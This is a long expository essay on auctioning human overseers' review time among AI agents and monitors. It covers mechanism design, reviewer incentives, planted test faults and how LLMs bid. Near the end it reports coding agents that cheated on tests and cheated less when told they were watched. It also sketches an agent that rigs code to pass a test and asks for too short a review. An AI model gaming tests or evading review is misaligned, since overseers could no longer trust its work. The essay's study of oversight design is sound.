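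In this example a tax of the right size does best, but only because all senders and all recipients are alike. When tastes differ, a flat tax can help only by driving out a class of senders, including those whose messages some people want. Loder and colleagues show that, with two classes, the tax can do better than bonds only if the recipients who like just one class of message are willing to give up that class entirely. Senders can also learn from bonds who wants what, because each recipient sets her own. This works only if recipients are honest, and some would gain more by pretending to be interested and collecting the deposits.

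After a good message, too, the recipient is tempted to keep the money. She can pocket the bond, put the sender on her free list and carry on the correspondence. Loder and colleagues suggest why she might return it:

- A refund shows the sender that she is interested.
- A reputation for refunds attracts senders who could not otherwise afford the risk.
- Recipients may have to compete for senders.
- People who will write to each other again can save themselves the trouble of charging each other.

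Most of this does little to protect an agent from an overseer, who is often the only reviewer available and has no need to attract more requests. The better remedy, which Loder and colleagues mention in passing, is to give the forfeited bonds to somebody else. This is easy in an auction with tokens, since the overseer has no use for them.

Even if the overseer who judges the review doesn't receive the forfeited deposits, they may still forget to record a verdict. If the auctioneer returns deposits by default, the deterrent disappears whenever the overseer is busy and forgets. If the auctioneer keeps them by default, honest bidders lose their deposits because of the overseer's mistake.

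John Levine objected to attention bonds on practical grounds in *Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice. Once messages carry money, he argued, criminals will issue fake bonds from fake banks, or trick people into writing to them and keep the payments. Email had no reliable way to verify who sent a message. PayPal then handled about 500,000 payments a day, and he estimated that bonds on even one message in a hundred would require about a thousand times as many. A two-dollar bond would also be a large part of a week's spending money for a student in Iraq or someone at a cybercafe in Ghana.

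Several of these problems would disappear inside one company, where the auctioneer issues the tokens and knows who owns each agent. But Levine pointed out that good authentication also allows more direct ways to deal with spam, such as reputation systems. A company that knows its bidders can keep a quality score for each, so a deposit is worth requiring mainly for new bidders and for those that can detect when a particular item is weak.

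Philip Raymond of the company Vanquish patented the technique, but the bond never became part of ordinary email, where strangers can still write to almost anyone for free.

### When only the bidder sees the result

Advertisers have long wanted to pay for sales instead of clicks. Agarwal, Athey and Yang report in *Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising* that a Google vice president, Marissa Mayer, called such a system "the Holy Grail". Advertisers would no longer have to guess what a click is worth or pay for fake clicks.

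Both sides can see a click, but only the advertiser can be sure of seeing a sale. An advertiser that pays for each sale therefore saves money by not reporting some of them. In an auction for review time, an agent that pays only when a review helps it would have the same reason to hide that help. With a deposit, the agent would instead be tempted to report every review as useful.

Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra (2008), in *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising*, designed a repeated auction that makes lying nearly pointless in the long run. Bidders don't bid. In some rounds, the auctioneer gives the place free to a bidder chosen at random. In the others, it gives the place to the bidder with the highest estimated value. The winner then reports what the place turned out to be worth, and the auctioneer updates its estimates. At any point, a bidder's total payments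 equal the sum, over the earlier rounds it won on the strength of its estimate, of the smaller of

- the best rival's value in that round, as the auctioneer estimates it now
- the bidder's own value in that round, as the auctioneer estimated it then.

Suppose a bidder has won ten such rounds with an estimated value of 6 per round, and the best rival's estimated value is 4. The bidder owes 40 in total. If later evidence lowers the rival's estimated value in those rounds to 3.5, the total falls to 35, and the auctioneer takes 5 off the next bill. The bidder gains nothing by reporting values of 4.5, because the price still depends on the rival. If it reports 3, it falls behind the rival and wins only the free rounds.

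Nazerzadeh and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the extra profit from lying becomes a negligible share of the total, provided that the other bidders are honest and the estimates become accurate quickly enough. The free rounds serve as random audits, but they are inefficient because the place often goes to a bidder with little use for it. The guarantee also applies only over many rounds, so it offers little protection against an agent that exists for one afternoon. *Ex-post IR Dynamic Auctions with Cost-per-Action Payments* (Shen, Wang and Zuo, 2018) uses credit accounts to design repeated auctions in which buyers don't end up paying more than their purchases proved to be worth.

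Agarwal and colleagues found another weakness that appears when advertisers can bid on several outcomes. Suppose a platform expects 5% of an ad's showings to lead to a newsletter sign-up and 5% to lead to a purchase, but the advertiser knows that the true figures are 1% and 9%. If the advertiser bids $2 for each outcome, the platform counts the bid as 20 cents a showing, and the advertiser pays 20 cents on average. If the advertiser instead bids $3.90 for a sign-up and 10 cents for a purchase, the platform still counts the bid as 20 cents, but the advertiser pays less than 5 cents on average.

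The advertiser can create such errors itself, for instance by breaking the link to one product and bidding a very large amount for sales of it. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which an advertiser switches between two outcomes this way, always wins, and never pays more than the minimum price. They expected platforms to restrict each advertiser to a single outcome. An auctioneer of review time who charges one price for "found a critical fault" and another for "led to a minor correction" should not let bidders choose the two prices separately.

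If bidders could choose between paying in advance and paying only for success, the two options would also attract different bidders. *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction* (Edelman and Lee, 2008) presents a model in which advertisers with the most productive websites prefer to pay by the click, and those with weaker sites prefer to pay by the purchase. Monitors that are seldom right would presumably choose to pay only for success.

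According to Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2024), in *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising*, platforms often restrict or ban payment per sale. The most common compromise is to let advertisers bid for a sale but charge them for a click or a showing. If an advertiser bids $10 for a sale and the platform predicts that 10% of clicks will lead to one, the advertiser pays up to $1 a click. Hiding sales doesn't directly reduce the bill, but it lowers the predicted rate and therefore the advertiser's chance of winning. In the paper's two-advertiser model, charging per sale earns the platform almost nothing when advertisers can hide sales, whereas the compromise gives them a reason to report accurately.

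For item C, the equivalent is to charge the monitor 36 tokens in advance and use the verdict only to update its score. A hopeless request then costs tokens, and one mistaken verdict harms the bidder less than losing a deposit would. This seems the best of the three rules for routine use. Its main drawback is that a monitor with few tokens pays for every honest warning that comes to nothing.

### Checking claims without charging anyone

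If an item's value to the bidder is unrelated to its value to the overseer, selling to the highest bidder is no better than drawing lots. This is one reason *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies allocation without money. In its model, someone has one thing to give away, such as a grant, and several people want it. Each knows how much good it would do if they received it, and the giver can check any claim at a cost.

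Every candidate would claim the maximum if nobody checked. The giver could always check the highest claim, but this wastes effort when all the claims are modest. The best rule sets a favoured candidate and a threshold. If every other candidate's claim, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favoured candidate wins without a check. Otherwise, the giver checks the candidate whose claim is highest after subtracting that cost, and that candidate wins if the claim is true.

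For example, suppose three monitors compete for the overseer's next hour. Each item's value to the overseer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a quick check reduces the overseer's payoff by 8. The threshold is then 32, so a rival has to claim at least 40 to trigger a check. At exactly 40, checking and not checking are equally good. Giving the hour to the favoured monitor unchecked is worth 50 on average. Checking, then choosing the better of the favoured monitor's item and a rival item worth 40, is worth 58 on average, or 50 after subtracting 8 for the check.

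No monitor gains by lying. The favoured monitor can't affect whether it wins unchecked, because that depends only on the others' claims, and the others never win without a check. But skipping checks can save little. In this example, always checking the highest claim is worth 67 on average, and the optimal rule is worth 67.6. An overseer whose checks take little time might as well use the simpler rule.

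Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that a candidate is more likely to be the right one to favour if it is hard to check, or if its value is generally high or predictable. When the prize is an hour of review, the worst result of favouring such a candidate is a wasted hour. Favouring it would be dangerous if the prize were permission to act, because the agent that is hardest to check might get permission without a check.

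Often nobody can check a claim until the overseer has spent the time reviewing it. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification* (2017) considers this case when whoever awards the prize can punish a false claim only to a limited extent. With many candidates, the best rule is to ask each one only whether its value is above a threshold. Those that say yes go on a shortlist, along with a random fraction of the rest, and the winner is drawn at random from that list. Including some of the rest gives weak candidates a reason to answer truthfully. If the harshest penalty takes away 40% of the prize's value, a candidate with a weak item needs at least 60% of a strong candidate's chance of being shortlisted, or it would do better to lie. The penalty is also limited for an agent with few tokens to lose, so a small deposit may not support anything more precise than this lottery.

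### Who decides that a review was useful?

All these rules, except the one that checks claims first, need a verdict afterwards, and some verdicts come late or never. Google lets some advertisers pay per sale or other result, and its conditions show which cases it considers safe. Besson (2018) announced the option in *Introducing pay for conversions in Display campaigns*, giving the example of an advertiser who sets a target of $10 per result, gets 30 results and pays $300. According to Google's *Use pay for conversions in Display campaigns*, an account needs more than 100 results in the past 30 days, and 90% of them must come within seven days of a click. Visits to physical stores don't count. A monitor that finds one serious flaw a year, months before anyone can confirm it, would fail the requirements on both volume and delay.

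The auctioneer could hold deposits until the outcome is clear, but that ties up tokens. A monitor that sends one warning a day, deposits 51 tokens with each, and waits 90 days for each verdict would have 4,590 tokens tied up. Some outcomes also never become clear. If an overseer stops a suspicious payment, for example, it may be impossible to tell whether fraud would have occurred.

Reviews that find nothing wrong are harder to judge. Suppose an item has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost 500, and a review that would catch it uses overseer time worth 20. The review saves 50 on average, so it is worth doing, but nine in ten such reviews find nothing. If a review counts as useful only when it leads to a change, the bidder loses its deposit nine times in ten, and will not bid unless the deposit is less than a ninth of what a success is worth to it.

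Judging bidders on the accuracy of their stated odds would be fairer. A standard method from forecasting is to charge 100 × (stated chance − result)², where the result is 1 if the review found a fault and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is 10%, a monitor that reports 10% pays 9 on average, and one that reports 50% pays 25. This removes the penalty for sending items that are worth checking but usually sound. The method still relies on the reviewer to notice any fault.

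The overseer has just read the item and is the obvious person to judge whether the review was useful, but may also want to justify the time spent or get through the queue. A second reviewer takes more human time, and a bidder can try to fool either of them by faking usefulness. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* describes a similar dilemma for organisations that pay AI providers by results, since human inspection and the latest AI judges are accurate but very expensive. A practical compromise would be a quick verdict from the overseer on every item and a careful second reading of a random few.

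### Paying the reviewer to look

An overseer who barely reads can also make a review look useless. Paying reviewers for accuracy could address this, but it becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right too, so looking closely brings little reward. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may reasonably accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

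Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI gets an item wrong with some probability, and the reviewer chooses how much effort to make. More effort catches more errors but costs the reviewer more. In the simplest case, effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors at a personal cost of e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct item, the reviewer does best by setting e to the AI's error rate times R. To get the reviewer to catch 80% of errors, the employer must set R to 0.8 divided by the error rate.

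| AI's error rate | Pay needed for each correct item | Average bonus per item with planted tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.64 |

The effort itself costs the reviewer only 0.32 per item. As long as pay depends only on accuracy, a better formula can slow the growth in pay but can't stop it. Neither spot-checking a random sample nor comparing reviewers with each other helps. The proof assumes pay can't fall below zero, so it doesn't cover large fines for missed errors, but few employees would accept those.

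As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting test items, shown in the last column of the table. The employer secretly replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of items and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. The reviewer's effort then depends on the share of test items and the size of the bonus rather than on how often the AI fails. If 5% of items are tests and the bonus is 16, the reviewer again catches 80% of errors, for an average bonus of 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 per item. The employer also has to prepare the tests and spend some of the reviewer's time on them.

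In experiments with data from an election survey and from protein research, Yin and colleagues found that their full method needed about 80% and 70% less money, respectively, than the alternatives to produce equally precise estimates. The method also chooses which items to send for review, so the saving doesn't come entirely from the tests. The experiments assumed that reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts, so we don't yet know how real reviewers would respond.

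Yin and colleagues argue that the incentive survives as long as reviewers can't be certain which items are tests. They recommend using mistakes that the AI really made in the past, which look like any other output. Invented mistakes are easier to produce in quantity but may look artificial, though they argue that this matters less for work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes most of the effort. With AI agents, old mistakes may not resemble those of a newer model. Someone must also make sure that a fault planted in real code never goes into use.

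An auction would ease the problem for part of the overseer's queue. If bids and scores work well, faults are much more common among the items that win slots than among all outputs. In the same model, pay of about 2.7 per correct verdict is enough when approving without reading would be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 80 when it would be wrong 1% of the time. Planted tests would then matter most for random audits and routine approvals, where faults are rare.

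The tests would also help the auctioneer set deposits. By slipping in old warnings known to be sound, it can measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. If they reject a quarter, a bidder with a value of 10 and a deposit of 5 will submit an item only if it has at least a 44% chance of being right. Cutting the deposit to about 3.3 brings the threshold back to one third.

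## Would AI agents have reason to bid honestly?

In a VCG auction, a bidder's best strategy is to bid its true value, and every price in the sixty-minute example depends on bidders doing so. The proof requires several conditions that an auction for review time only partly meets.

| The proof assumes that | In an auction for review time |
|---|---|
| Each bidder knows what winning is worth to it | An owner may know what a fault would cost, but its agent can badly misjudge how likely a fault is |
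| That value doesn't depend on what other bidders know | Usually true of an agent's question, but false when all the bidders are guessing at the same thing, such as the overseer's skill |
| Bids don't affect quality scores | False if the auctioneer updates scores after each review, because the bids decide which items get reviewed |
| Budgets don't limit bids | False, because the auctioneer limits tokens on purpose |
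| Each auction is separate from the next | False if tokens or scores carry over |

### When bidders share an unknown

The robots in Costen and colleagues' study didn't know how skilled their shared operator was, and agents that share an overseer are in the same position. Suppose a review is worth 50 tokens to each of three agents, but their estimates, based on their own past reviews, are 30, 55 and 65. If each bids its estimate, the third agent wins and pays the second-highest bid, 55, for a loss of 5. Economists call this the winner's curse. The winner tends to be the bidder that overestimated most, so a careful bidder bids less than its estimate. How much less depends on the number of rivals and how unreliable the estimates are.

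Language models have bid less accurately when they had to estimate an item's value. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had models bid in groups of three and measured how far their bids were from the theoretically best ones. In second-price auctions where each bidder knew its own value, GPT-5 mini's average error was 0.2% of the average best bid. When the bidders had only rough signals of a value they all shared, it was 14.8%. GPT-4o's error rose from 8.7% to 40.6%. The shared-value figures come from small samples, with only 30 bids for GPT-5 mini. An auctioneer could reduce the guesswork for bidders by publishing how often the overseer catches planted faults.

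An agent's values may also change with its instructions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if they do, then whatever the payment rule, there are prompts under which at least one agent can sometimes do better by reporting dishonestly. This is a problem mainly when the agent itself counts as the bidder. If the tokens belong to the owner, changing the prompt doesn't change what the owner gains from a review.

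### Scores learned from earlier reviews

A new monitor has a reason to overbid if winning will improve its score. Under the starting record described earlier, ten imaginary reviews with one useful, its score is 0.1. Suppose its warnings are actually sound half the time, a useful review is worth 100 tokens to it, and the best rival's weighted bid is 15. An honest bid of 100 has a weighted value of 10 and loses. A bid of 160 wins. If the review proves useful, the monitor pays 150 tokens, a net loss of 50, but its score rises to 2 in 11, or about 0.18. From then on an honest bid wins, the price for a useful review is about 83 tokens, and further successes lower it.

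This lie does little harm, because the monitor is better than its score suggests. But an overconfident monitor would bid the same way, and the auctioneer couldn't tell the two monitors apart.

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) explains why the auctioneer can't easily correct this through prices. To make honesty the best strategy, the auctioneer has to work out how the bidder would have fared with lower bids. When scores change over time, that means replaying the whole sequence of auctions. If one monitor had bid lower, the overseer would have read other items, and the results would have changed later scores. Nobody knows those results, because the reviews never took place.

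They prove that in an honest auction with two bidders and no random choices, if a review's result can affect who wins later, bids must play no part in deciding who gets that review. The condition is slightly weaker with more bidders. Their simplest honest rule lets the bidders take turns for a fixed number of rounds and measures how often each one's items succeed. It then gives all the remaining rounds to the bidder with the best combination of success rate and bid. In an auction for review time, the auctioneer could then update quality scores only from the random audits, and would have to ignore the results of every review that a bidder won.

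Ignoring so much evidence substantially increases regret, the usual measure of value lost compared with always choosing the best bidder. Over T rounds, worst-case regret grows like √T for the best ordinary learning methods, but at least as fast as T^(2/3) for honest rules of this kind.

| Reviews (T) | √T | T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how losses grow but not how much an office would lose. The gap between honest rules and ordinary methods widens when one bidder is clearly better than the rest, because ordinary methods then identify that bidder quickly. For more than two bidders, the bound on honest rules requires an extra assumption.

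Devanur and Kakade independently found the same T^(2/3) limit for two bidders. *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) points out that they measured the seller's lost revenue, whereas Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins measured everyone's lost value. Everyone's lost value matters more when the payments are tokens.

Random choices can bring regret back down to about √T. The method in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) occasionally lowers a bid at random and pays the bidder a large rebate when it does. This makes the price right on average without replaying the past. For example, a monitor with no rivals should pay nothing. If it bids 10 and the auctioneer lowers one bid in a hundred, it pays 10 in 99 cases and receives 990 in the other, for an average of zero. However, a monitor with few tokens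 could run out before it receives a rebate. Wilkens and Sivan later showed that, in the worst case, no method of this general kind can make payments steadier without losing more value.

Nazerzadeh and colleagues' repeated auction uses no bids. It estimates values from what winners report and gives some rounds away free. *No Bidding, No Regret* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2023) simplifies the report to a yes-or-no answer. The auctioneer asks the winner whether the result was worth more than a certain amount, and in the free rounds it picks that amount at random. An agent that always values a review at 70 on a scale of 0 to 100 will say yes to about 70% of random amounts, so the auctioneer can estimate the value from the agent's answers.

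The agent never has to state an exact value, and the auctioneer charges the second-highest estimate without revising old bills. An agent can still gain by lying, but Robertson and Koyejo prove that the gain is at most six times the auctioneer's accumulated estimation error. If the estimates improve fast enough, the gain becomes a negligible share of the total over many rounds. Regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) or √T, depending on how quickly the auctioneer learns. In a simulation with 10 agents and 5,000 rounds, the method produced clearly more value than assigning work at random. Robertson and Koyejo warn that an agent could open extra accounts to collect more free rounds. Software could do this easily, so free rounds should go to owners rather than agents.

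An auction may be tolerable even if bidders could gain slightly by lying. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins accept that such an approximate guarantee is enough if bidders would lie only for a large gain. But they object that bidders may lie even for a small gain, and that expecting others to lie can strengthen each bidder's own reason to do so.

### Duplicates and tiredness

The VCG calculation must also include any effect one review has on the value of another. For example, suppose two monitors report the same fault and the overseer has two equal slots. A monitor's owner gets credit only if its report is the one that leads to the fix. Monitor A's weighted bid is 50, monitor B's is 45, and an unrelated question has a weighted bid of 20.

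An auctioneer who doesn't notice the duplicate sells the slots to A and B for 20 each. The overseer learns nothing new from the second report, so the two reviews produce a value of 50. The right choice is A and the question, worth 70. A then pays 45, the difference between the 65 the others would have produced without A (B and the question) and the 20 they produce with A. The question's bidder pays nothing, since its slot would otherwise have gone to a useless duplicate.

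To do this, the auctioneer has to recognise duplicates before the overseer reads them, even though one monitor may describe a slow page and the other a failing database query. Wrongly merging two different faults also loses value. If B's fault were separate, the best choice would be A and B, worth 95, and the auctioneer would lose 25 by choosing the question instead. A second report can also be evidence that the first is right, so the auctioneer should raise A's quality score if the two monitors tend to make different mistakes.

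Tiredness affects later items in a similar way. Suppose there is time for a long code review with a weighted bid of 60 and two short questions with weighted bids of 40 and 20. If the overseer reads the code first, the value of each question falls by 25%. Each question the overseer answers before the code review lowers the review's value by 5%.

| Order | Value of the code review | Value of the questions | Total |
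|---|---|---|---|
| Code first | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Questions first | 54 | 60 | 114 |

The auction puts the questions first and charges 3 for each because it tires the overseer. If the code is urgent and has to go first, its owner pays 15, the value the questions lose by going later. If the auction ignored tiredness, it would charge nothing, because there is time for all three items.

It is hard to find out whether the loss is really a quarter. The auctioneer could plant faults in the items that follow long and short reviews and compare how many the overseer catches in each group. By a standard sample-size calculation, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 planted faults per group. Few overseers will see that many soon, so a company would probably have to use an average across its overseers. The price would then be wrong for anyone who tires unusually fast or slowly.

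### Budgets and bidding programs

Bidders in a second-price auction bid honestly because paying more than a review is worth leaves them worse off. This reasoning fails if a bidder is judged only on its totals, as the programs that bid for advertisers often are. A typical program is instructed to get as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) surveys research on these programs.

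Suppose two owners give their programs that instruction. A morning review is worth 20 to the first owner and nothing to the second, and an afternoon review is worth 2 to the first and 18 to the second. With honest bids, each owner wins one review and the total value is 38. But the first program gets the morning review for free, so it can overpay for the afternoon one. It bids 20 for the afternoon review, wins, and pays 18. It has won reviews worth 22 for 18 tokens, as instructed. The second program would have to pay 20 for a review worth 18, so it does not outbid the first, and the total value falls to 22.

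In 2019 Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that such programs obtain at least half of the best possible value under VCG. These programs have no reason to bid below value, so when a single review goes to the wrong bidder, the winner pays at least what the right bidder would have gained. Total payments can't exceed the total value won, so the misallocated reviews can't have been worth more to the right bidders than the total value the auction achieved. Mehta showed in 2022, in a paper cited by *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), that a randomised auction can do better than VCG. With two bidders it guarantees about 53% of the best possible value instead of 50%, though the advantage disappears as the number of bidders grows. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) studies whether advertisers have reason to be honest with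 the bidding program.

Tokens with no outside use lead to a similar distortion. An owner with a fixed budget wants the most value per token, so its program multiplies all its values by the same factor to set its bids. If the budget covers only reviews that bring at least 2 units of value per token, the program bids half of each value. An owner with too many tokens might bid double. The auctioneer can still tell which items each owner values most, but can compare bids between owners only if the planner has issued each owner about as many tokens as honest bidding would use.

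An agent that ignored the future would avoid this problem. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes an earlier proof that honest bidding is best in a chain of second-price auctions when each agent considers only the current sale. An owner could tell its agents to bid that way, but it would run out of tokens sooner than an owner who didn't.

### Honest bids that are wrong

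An incentive-compatible auction reveals what a bidder believes, but that belief may be false. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models how likely they were to fix each of 93 real software bugs in one attempt, and how much text they would have to process to do it. It turned their answers into bids for the work, each stating the payment a model would need for success. In each simulated auction, one model won if its bid was below a random limit, and the payment for success was set at that limit, so honest bidding was the best strategy.

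| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 fixed the same share of bugs, but Gemini won about sixteen times as many auctions. It also made the largest profit, because the cautious models turned down work they could have done. Showing each model its own past record made its stated chances of success more accurate, but average profit didn't improve and stayed far below what the models would have earned with perfect knowledge.

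Fradkin and Krishnan also tried a form of bidding on 50 live tasks. The models solved 27 when a central AI router assigned the work, 23 when they bid for it, and 28 when they bid after seeing their own records. They had solved 29 in an earlier run of the ordinary bidding system, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

In an auction for review time, a monitor that is too sure of its warnings would bid too much, while an agent that is too sure of its own work would bid too little. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Suppose an undetected fault would cost the owner 100, and a review would catch it. Such an agent would see a 23% chance of a fault and honestly bid 23 for a review that is really worth 78. A well-calibrated agent that succeeds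 60% of the time would bid 40 and win, so the overseer would review the work that is less likely to be faulty.

The design described earlier can partly correct for this, because bidders state the value of a useful review separately from the chance that it will be useful. The owner states 100, and the auctioneer can replace the agent's 23% with a figure based on its record. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) supports such a correction, since it found that agents' stated confidence helped rank cases but was too high to use as a probability. *Agora* (2026), a system that auctions tasks among AI agents, computes the bids itself from corrected confidence and running costs.

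The auctioneer could also change how it asks agents to estimate their chances of success. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, agents judged their chances most accurately when the prompt told them to look for bugs. Estimates made before starting the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident on long tasks, but less so when they had more information about the task.

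### How language models bid in experiments

Most experiments tell each model its value and test only whether it bids that value. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions among three bidders with values from $0 to $49. They compared sealed bids with a rising price, where a bidder only decides at each step whether to stay in. Both versions have the same winner and price if everyone bids honestly. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

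| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

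Telling these models that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win or a loss cut it to $1.29. Asking them to think about what their rivals would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. An auctioneer should therefore explain the rule briefly and leave out advice about strategy.

More capable models bid accurately with little need for the help, with an average error of 3 cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It had often worked out the best strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bids. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Newer models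 have since replaced all four, so an auctioneer would have to test the exact wording on whichever models are bidding.

Simple rules matter more for small models, which an owner might use to save money. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small models a value and a short list of possible bids, each with its chance of winning. Winners paid their own bids, so the models had to balance the chance of winning against the profit. With reasoning fixed at 768 text tokens, wrong answers cost the models 7–17% of the profit a calculator would have made. The models rarely got the arithmetic wrong, but they often computed the best option and then chose another, typically the highest bid. Five of the models could also reason for up to 4,096 tokens, which closed 91–100% of the gap between bidding without reasoning and using the calculator. When the formula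 is this simple, an owner might as well let ordinary software place the bid.

The outcome of an auction may not show whether the bids were honest. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, in which three bidders had values such as 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every time. That winner always bid exactly its value with the larger model, but did so only once in 30 auctions with the smaller one, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. If the values had been closer together, inaccurate bids could have made the wrong bidder win. An owner who switches models may therefore change how honestly its agent bids without anyone noticing, unless the auctioneer runs test auctions with known values.

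Honesty was the most profitable strategy in the second-price auctions run by Zhu and colleagues and by Albayaydh and Zhao. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) also tested rules that reward lying, in markets that match participants with places according to their stated preferences. The agents were more truthful when honesty was the best strategy, and misreported their preferences thoroughly when lying helped them. Capable agents may therefore learn to exploit limited budgets and changing scores in an auction for review time, even if they bid honestly in a simple second-price auction.

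## What about outputs whose makers would rather not be reviewed?

Advertisers pay to be seen even when their ads are bad, so bad ads enter a search engine's auction, where quality scores and charges can keep them off the page. In an auction for review time, the outputs that most need review may never enter, because their makers would prefer that nobody looked at them. A quality score can't fix this because the auctioneer multiplies it by the bid, and the result is zero when the bid is zero.

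### The argument, and where it applies

The objection rests on four premises:

1. The overseer reads only items that somebody bids for.
2. A maker bids for a review only if it expects to gain from one.
3. The maker of a faulty output often expects to lose from a careful review.
4. Nobody else knows enough about the output to bid in the maker's place.

If all four conditions hold, faulty outputs go unread even when owners bid honestly. Suppose an owner gains 50 tokens if a code change goes live today, and the owner's agent has rigged the code to pass a test. A careful review would delay the release and cut the gain to 20. The review is worth −30 tokens to the owner, so the honest bid is zero.

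An owner with a deadline has the same motive to avoid review as a scheming AI. But AI agents do sometimes behave differently when they expect to be reviewed. *Truthgate* (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cheated on 22 of 60. When the instructions added that an AI reviewer would read the whole transcript to check for cheating, it cheated on 8.

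The objection doesn't apply to an agent's question or to a warning a monitor has already raised, because each has a bidder who wants it read.

This problem partly applies to approvals. An agent that can't continue without approval will bid, but for the shortest review it can get. For example, it may ask for five minutes when its doubtful change needs 45. It may also influence what the overseer sees in that time, since developers build agents to "surface their own processing on their own terms", as Mitchell and colleagues put it.

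The objection applies fully to hidden faults in work that needs no approval, unless the owner would lose tokens because of the fault. For example, an owner who would lose 500 tokens next month if the code failed should want the review.

### Letting others bid

One option is to let others bid for a review. A monitor or another team's agent reads the output and bids if it suspects a fault. It puts down a deposit and earns a reward if the overseer confirms the fault.

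Blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party controls, already use arrangements like this. In the simplest model in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023), one party makes a claim and puts down a deposit. Another party can check the claim at a cost, and takes the deposit if the claim is false. In practice, the checker gets only part of the deposit and the system destroys the rest. Otherwise, an owner could have one agent make a false claim and another expose it without losing any money.

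The reward has to cover all the checks that find nothing. If each check costs k, a share f of outputs is faulty, and a check of a faulty output leads to a confirmed finding with probability d, checking pays only if

reward ≥ k ÷ (f × d).

Suppose a check costs 1 token, the monitor notices 80% of faults, and the overseer confirms 75% of those, so d is 0.6. The reward must be at least 17 tokens if 10% of outputs are faulty, 167 if 1% are, and 1,667 if 0.1% are. The average payout stays at about 1 token per output checked, but the monitor's income becomes much less steady as faults get rarer. At the lowest fault rate, a monitor that checks 1,000 outputs has a 55% chance of earning nothing, so it would need credit or a large starting balance.

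Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe TrueBit, a market in which people pay others to run computations. They point out that paying for each check gives nobody a reason to check properly, while paying only for errors found attracts checkers only if they expect errors. TrueBit therefore requires whoever does the work to submit a wrong answer in about one of every 1,000 tasks, and pays a large jackpot for catching it. They estimated that checking would add 500–5,000% to the cost of a task. A monitor that reads an output without redoing the work could add less.

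The planted tests described earlier for human reviewers would serve the same purpose for monitors. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) warns that if only some participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may look only at those participants' work. An auctioneer should therefore plant faults in every owner's outputs.

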